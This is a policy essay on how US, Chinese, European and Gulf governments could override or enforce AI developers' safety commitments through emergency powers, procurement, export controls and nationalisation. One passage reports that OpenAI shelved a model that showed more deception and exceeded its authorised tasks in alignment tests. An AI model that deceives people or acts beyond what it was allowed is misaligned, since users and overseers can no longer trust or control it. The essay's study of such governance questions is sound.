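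Title I of the Defense Production Act contains two powers. One lets the government make a company fill its orders before anyone else's. Agencies use it regularly, and it would have given the Pentagon quicker access to Claude on the usual terms. The other lets the president make a company accept a contract, and allocate materials and services on whatever conditions the president considers necessary. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that the government used this power to ration copper and aluminium in the 1950s and to redirect vaccines and test kits during the COVID-19 pandemic. Otherwise the power is largely untested.

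The strength of the government's case would depend on what it ordered. If it demanded Claude without the contract's use restrictions but did not ask for changes to the model, it would argue that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic would answer that this was a new product, because it does not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms, but the department can set both protections aside. Rozenshtein thinks the act's broad wording arguably favours the government. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, said neither side's argument was "a slam dunk".

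An order to retrain Claude without its refusals would be much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, argues that Congress would have had to say so clearly if it wanted companies to make things they do not ordinarily make. The government could reply that the Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. A judge might also treat forced retraining as compelled speech, though courts have not settled whether training choices are speech at all. In 2016 a New York magistrate refused to order Apple to help unlock an iPhone, but the government relied on an older law that gave it much less authority.

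Forcing a company to retrain a model is also difficult in practice, because an order cannot make reluctant researchers work carefully, and many of them could resign. A government could instead order the company to hand over the weights, and a small team of its own could probably do the retraining. However, nobody has tested whether weights count as "materials" that the president may allocate.

Wilfully disobeying a DPA order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Rozenshtein expects a developer to comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can sometimes grant within days. The act also protects companies that obey from damages claims over the consequences, which removes one legal reason for refusing. Baker notes that officials can sometimes get their way just by having such a law available. In the end the Pentagon chose the supply-chain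 designation. Rozenshtein points out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation implied that Claude was too risky to keep using, while the DPA threat implied that the Pentagon could not do without it.

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and agencies could not issue new priority contracts during that time, though the law firm Haynes Boone thought they could arguably still place priority orders under existing ones. A stopgap spending law that Trump signed on 2 September 2026 moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). In early December the government therefore still had the power, but would lose it within days unless Congress extended it again. The government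 was using the act heavily in the meantime. Trump invoked it in June to rebuild weapon stocks after the fighting with Iran, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). In October, CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported a plan to use it for petrol and diesel.

A pending bill would extend the act to September 2031 and narrow Title I. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the president could then use Title I only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but by mid-August it had no counterpart in the Senate. Presidents can get around the limit by declaring a national emergency themselves, but the limit would have forced Trump to do so publicly before using Title I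 in a contract dispute.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the U.S. president can declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and then block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. This could stop a developer from serving foreign customers or taking Gulf investment almost overnight, but it would not let the president rewrite a domestic contract. The act exempts informational materials, and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's ban on TikTok. A chatbot company could make the same argument about the text it sends to users abroad.

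### Emergency laws in China, Europe and the Gulf

China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the Standing Committee of the national legislature to order full or partial mobilisation when the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is threatened. The state can then requisition private property, control sectors including telecommunications and information networks, and call up civilians for defence work. It could therefore take over a developer's servers and summon its engineers. A 2020 revision of the separate National Defence Law added threats to China's "development interests" as a ground for mobilisation, which officials might interpret to include a foreign blockade on chips.

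China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, lets governments from county level upwards requisition equipment and premises to deal with accidents and public security incidents, but they must return the property and pay compensation. The State Council's national emergency plan of February 2025 mentions AI security among the risks that officials should monitor. No Chinese government is known to have used any of these laws against an AI developer. Officials would seldom need to, because they can already suspend a chatbot or summon its founder outside an emergency.

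The EU's Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, which has applied since May 2026, was a response to the shortages and border closures of the pandemic. Once member states' ministers declare an emergency, which can last up to six months at a time, the Commission can ask companies to prioritize orders for crisis-relevant goods and services. A company may decline if it explains why. The act leaves national security to the member states, so it is poorly suited to obtaining a model, but the Commission might use it to request cloud capacity after a large cyberattack.

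National governments in Europe have stronger powers. A French law of 2023 lets the cabinet requisition people, goods and services by decree when there is a threat to the country's essential activities or the protection of its people. France has also acted quickly against a technology company. In May 2024, during riots in New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, the government blocked TikTok there for two weeks. Eight days into the ban, the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, declined to suspend it. The court declared the ban unlawful in April 2025, ten months after it had ended.

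In the UAE, the president and cabinet can issue an urgent decree with the force of law, which they must send within a week to the council of the seven emirates' rulers for approval. Saudi Arabia's Basic Law allows the king to take urgent measures against a danger to the state. A Gulf ruler can do much the same by ordinary decree, so an emergency changes the ruler's legal position little. It may do more to change what foreign partners such as Microsoft and the US government will tolerate.

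### Nationalisation

A government that owned an AI developer would not need to threaten it, but a US president who wanted to take over a whole AI company would probably need a new law. President Truman seized most American steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful 55 days later. The original Defense Production Act (DPA) let the government requisition property, but that power lapsed on 30 June 1953 (Nicastro 2024). The Military Selective Service Act still lets the president take over a plant that refuses a compulsory military order, but its wording fits a munitions factory better than an online service.

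The Constitution would also require the government to pay just compensation. Anthropic's flotation valued that company alone at $1.5 trillion, roughly a fifth of annual federal spending.

Controlling a company without owning it costs a government less, but it can still go wrong. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law on the availability of goods to gain a veto over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and European carmakers ran short of chips. After seven weeks the minister suspended the order.

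The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* expects Washington to move toward ownership in stages. Officials would first ask for test results and reports, then attach conditions to training and release, then draw the companies into classified work with government claims on their capacity. Takeover would become a serious option only if these measures fall short or after a crisis. The article lists four events that could speed this up: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a jump in capability that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a Chinese breakthrough. A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn already mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence.

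According to the same article, Beijing is further from formally seizing AI companies than many Americans assume, because it can steer them through licences, computing power and state partners. It might change course if an indispensable developer resisted guidance, if a war over Taiwan began, or if an American company crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms. Even then, according to the article, tighter licensing and compulsory government access would be likely to come before any change of ownership. China's developers rely on researchers who could leave, and a laboratory that answered mainly to officials might fall behind.

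The case for public ownership rests on security and competition. A state can guard model weights with resources that no company has, and a single national project would have no domestic rival to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that start-ups could not safely handle superintelligence and that the US government would end up running its own project. Voters can also remove a government but not a company's board.

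The main objection to nationalisation is that it would remove two checks on safety commitments, a company's ability to refuse the state and a regulator's ability to punish the company. The Cairo Review adds that a foreign rival would see a nationalised laboratory as a weapons programme and speed up its own.

America's nuclear history offers evidence that state ownership can either weaken or preserve safety commitments. In December 1949 the government's plutonium plant at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine as part of work on detecting Soviet plants, and the public did not find out until 1986. Yet the US Navy has run reactors since the 1950s and reports no reactor accident. Its reactor programme has a strong safety office whose director serves a fixed eight-year term, so a commander under time pressure cannot easily replace a director who objects. Whether a state-owned AI laboratory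 would keep its safety commitments may depend on whether legislators gave it such an office.

### A wartime demand to drop a use restriction

The closest thing to an observed case of a safety commitment tested in a crisis is the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, which expired a day before the war with Iran began. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, but they stopped limiting most of the Pentagon's work once the Pentagon bought from rivals. A government with several suppliers can get around a company's commitment by replacing that company.

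Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) puts the company's annualised revenue at $14 billion in February, while its Pentagon agreement was worth about $100 million a year, or 0.7% of that. Refusing also brought customers. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store on 28 February, and some users reportedly deleted ChatGPT after OpenAI's deal. A developer with one large military customer and no popular product would have found the decision much harder.

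If the Pentagon had no substitute for a model, it would have a stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act (DPA). The D.C. Circuit's April order suggests that the court would not intervene quickly. Congress could act, but slowly. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to the DPA threat within a day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), but the deadline did not change. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the draft defence bills for fiscal 2027 contain provisions on autonomous weapons and AI purchasing. These could write limits into law before the next such dispute.

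In a crisis, China's military and Party leadership would decide whether safety commitments still applied, within hours if necessary, and no court would stop them. They might never have to decide, since the army can download most leading Chinese models. The Cairo Review reports no evidence that Chinese developers are deeply involved in the military industry, so there may be few restrictions to lift in a war.

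A European army would act under national law. France could requisition a service by decree, and the company could ask the Council of State for an urgent ruling, which normally comes within 48 hours in cases about fundamental freedoms. The TikTok case suggests that judges would be reluctant to intervene while the danger lasted. Mistral has no known military restrictions for France to override. In the Gulf, a ruler could instruct the board of G42 or Humain with a single phone call. But to get safeguards removed from an American model hosted there, a ruler would have to persuade its developer, such as OpenAI, and the US government would want a say.

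### A released model that turns out to be dangerous

Here the state's interest usually matches the developer's commitment. The June order against Fable 5 followed a warning from Amazon and ended with a stricter filter. Amazon also supplies Anthropic with computing, and The Cairo Review concludes that cloud companies may become informal regulators because they see how developers run and secure their models. A cloud company that sells its own models also has a commercial interest in warning about a competitor.

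Once a model's weights are published, a government can do little more than make copies harder to find and punish people who use them for crimes.

China's regulators have shown that they can remove a product quickly. On 2 July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the Cyberspace Administration announced a security review, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The app did not return until January 2023. No judge was involved. Officials could do the same to a chatbot, and they would probably move fastest if the danger were political. A biological danger might take longer to recognise, because there is no official test for one.

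As of early December, the European Commission had not used its power to bar a dangerous model. Italy's privacy authority has acted quickly against chatbots, but it would need a privacy problem to act on.

Gulf governments control their networks closely. The UAE has blocked voice calls on WhatsApp for years, and it could block a chatbot within a day. It would be much less likely to withdraw a model that endangered people in other countries and earned money for one of its state companies.

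### A rival's sudden advance

Developers feel the pressure to skip tests before governments do. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model caused a sharp fall in American technology shares, and Altman said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". That April the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI now gave some safety testers days to examine a model, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. In the same month it added the clause on adjusting its requirements when rivals take risks.

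American officials did not have to ask for any of this and could not easily have forbidden it. No federal law requires a test. California could punish a developer that skipped a test promised in its framework, but a company can lawfully rewrite the framework first. If a Chinese model suddenly took the lead, the White House could make the problem worse by shortening the 30-day review, using the DPA to move a developer to the front of the queue for chips, or making clear that it expected a quick release. It could instead hold every American company to the same tests, which would remove much of the pressure to cheat. Nothing in the June executive order suggests which it would choose.

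China has already loosened rules while trying to catch up. The Cyberspace Administration's draft measures of April 2023, published months after ChatGPT appeared, would have required providers to ensure that generated content was true and accurate, and to retrain a model within three months if it produced banned content. The final version in July dropped the three-month deadline, required only effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted models that a company does not offer to the public. If an American laboratory announced a decisive breakthrough, Beijing could also speed up approvals. It would probably keep the political tests, and China has no compulsory tests for catastrophic risk that it could remove.

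The EU would find it hardest to formally waive testing, because the requirements are in a statute that only Parliament and the Council can change. But the Commission could immediately get a similar effect by sending companies fewer requests and opening no cases. In the Gulf, G42's framework promises a pause if security falls short. G42's chairman would decide whether to keep that promise, and he is also national security adviser to the UAE, which would be falling behind.

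### The three crises side by side

The table marks a result as observed when a government or company has publicly done it, and as inferred when it follows from the law and similar cases.

| Crisis | System | Who decides, on what authority | Speed | Who could stop it | Likelier result for the commitment | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War: drop a use restriction | United States | Secretary of War under purchasing law; president under the DPA | Days | Courts, Congress | Overridden, mainly by changing supplier | Change of supplier observed; use of the DPA inferred |
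| | China | Military and Party leaders under mobilisation and intelligence laws | Hours or days | No independent body | Overridden | Inferred |
| | EU | National governments under requisition laws | Days | National courts, perhaps late | Overridden | Inferred |
| | Gulf | Ruler, by decree or through the board | Hours | Nobody at home; Washington for American models | Overridden | Inferred |
| Released model is dangerous | United States | Commerce Department under export law | 90 minutes | Courts, late | Enforced if the model is closed | Observed once |
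| | China | Cyberspace Administration | Days | No independent body | Enforced, most reliably for political risks | Inferred from other products |
| | EU | Commission under the AI Act; national regulators | Days for regulators; unknown for the Commission | EU and national courts, late | Enforced if the model is closed | Inferred from privacy cases |
| | Gulf | Ruler or telecoms regulator | Hours | Nobody at home | Enforced if the danger is local | Inferred |
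| Rival's advance: skip testing | United States | The company, then the White House | Days or weeks | Company boards; California, weakly | Loosened | Observed in companies; White House role inferred |
| | China | Cyberspace Administration and Party leaders | Weeks or months | No independent body | Loosened | Observed in the 2023 rules; otherwise inferred |
| | EU | Commission, by not enforcing; legislators, by amending | Immediate or months | Parliament, ministers | Law holds, enforcement softens | Inferred |
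| | Gulf | Ruler and board | Hours | Microsoft, in G42's case | Loosened | Inferred |

### Overrides that leave no trace

Most of the observed cases are American, perhaps more because of greater publicity in the United States than because of differences in conduct. The emails became public because Anthropic sued and a judge published them. If a Chinese or Emirati developer received the same demand, no court would publish the evidence, and the developer would have good reasons to keep quiet.

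The absence of reported overrides is strong evidence that none occurred in the United States, but weak evidence for China and the Gulf, where an override is less likely to become public. Suppose that officials in China have overridden ten safety commitments and that each override had a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that outsiders would have heard of none is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If American officials had overridden only two, each with an 80% chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing of neither would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. These figures are invented, but the conclusion would be the same for other figures with a similar gap in the chance of publicity.

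The silence could also hide the opposite, that Chinese officials privately told a developer to hold back a model. Journalists did learn of the Manus exit bans and the travel permits from unnamed people, but a private conversation about a test result would probably be harder to discover than a founder being unable to go home.

The American evidence is also narrow, because it comes from one administration and the two strongest cases both involve Anthropic, a company with unusual principles, plenty of money and good lawyers. Another developer might have given in before anyone outside the company noticed a dispute.

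### When companies decide for themselves

Companies also keep or loosen safety commitments without state involvement. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The *Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. No government is known to have asked for the decision. OpenAI was competing hard with Anthropic and Google at the time, and such pressure tends to loosen commitments.

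Cancelling the model cost OpenAI less than one might expect. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions would have sold badly and caused expensive accidents, so OpenAI's commercial interests largely matched its safety commitments. OpenAI also had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by November. Those commitments would be harder to keep if customers loved a model and it failed only a test for help with biological weapons.

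On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, though no government had asked it to. Two days later, it refused the Pentagon's ultimatum and kept two use restrictions despite heavy government pressure. Commercial costs explain much of the difference. The restrictions affected a small part of its sales, whereas a pause would have stopped its main business while rivals carried on.

Smaller changes attract less notice. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its next level of models so that the standard no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. Anthropic could argue that few companies can defend against their own most trusted staff, but it made the change only eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, which had to meet the standard.

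Governments influenced some of these choices by doing nothing, as Anthropic's complaint about missing federal rules suggests. Inaction can weaken a commitment by leaving one company to keep it while its competitors do not, and a comparison that counts only state action would miss this effect.

### Keeping enforcement apart from override

The political scientist Barry Weingast wrote in 1995 that a government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate wealth. The pessimistic version for AI is that any state able to stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous model could also make it release one. The condition for yielding described earlier supports this view.

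Institutions can let a government use a power in one direction but not the other. *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, gives the classic example. After 1688, the English Crown needed Parliament's consent to change its financial promises. Lenders could trust it more easily because it could no longer default at will, so it was able to borrow more. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697.

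Some AI laws let the state demand stronger safeguards but not weaker ones. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission restrict or withdraw a model, but not order a release or the removal of a safeguard. SB 53 lets California punish a company for breaking its own safety framework, but does not let the state make the company weaken it. The Defense Production Act has no such limit, and neither does the government's power to choose its suppliers.

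Export controls only let the Commerce Department forbid things, but it can use them as leverage by offering to lift a ban in exchange for something else. In June it settled for a stronger filter and earlier access. The law would not have prevented it from asking for looser terms with the Pentagon, and a private letter would have kept the request secret. Such a trade would be much harder to conceal if the department published its reason for each order and its conditions for lifting it.

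The Anthropic cases are the fairest test of whether courts help. Judges left the Pentagon's exclusion of the company in place but quickly blocked the much costlier ban on commercial dealings. The government could still punish Anthropic for its restrictions, but only through its own purchasing. In China or the Gulf, a company would have had to negotiate over the entire threat, because no judge would have removed the part that had no legal basis.

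That protection is weaker in a war or against a very short order. An expiry date can help, since the government must ask for the power again. The Defense Production Act has had one since 1950, though Congress has almost always renewed it with few changes.
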